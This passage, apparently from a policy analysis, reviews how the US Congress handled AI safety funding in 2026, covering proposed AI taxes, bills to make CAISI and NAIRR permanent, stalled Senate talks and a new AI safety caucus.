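Safety would also have to compete for the revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House proposal to spend revenue from a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The stock would go into a public fund to pay for dividends, housing and other needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Many more voters would receive dividends or child care than safety research grants.

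Companies are sometimes willing to pay for oversight. Since 1992, drugmakers have paid fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. They accepted the fees because faster reviews let them start selling sooner. AI developers might similarly accept a testing fee, but only if they had to pass the test before selling a model. Congress would first have to make passing the test a legal requirement.

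### What Congress has done with the money

The safety-related funding that made the clearest progress did so before public concern rose in the fall. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to make CAISI permanent, and 29–0 for a separate bill to do the same for NAIRR. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, up from at most $10 million in 2026. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the agency needed. Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

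Neither bill appears to have advanced further by early December, and no other bill to fund AI safety seems to have advanced since September. On September 10, after a summer of AI security incidents, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

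Democrats continued to make their own proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a Senate framework for "catastrophic" risks. Twenty-six House members founded an AI safety caucus in November. Seven were Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), even though the White House still opposed regulation.

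This record partly supports Arbel's argument. He was right that binding rules would be hard to pass, and small safety programs have won votes from both parties. But when concern about AI rose, the most prominent new proposals were for rules and liability, and Congress did not turn to subsidies as the easier alternative.
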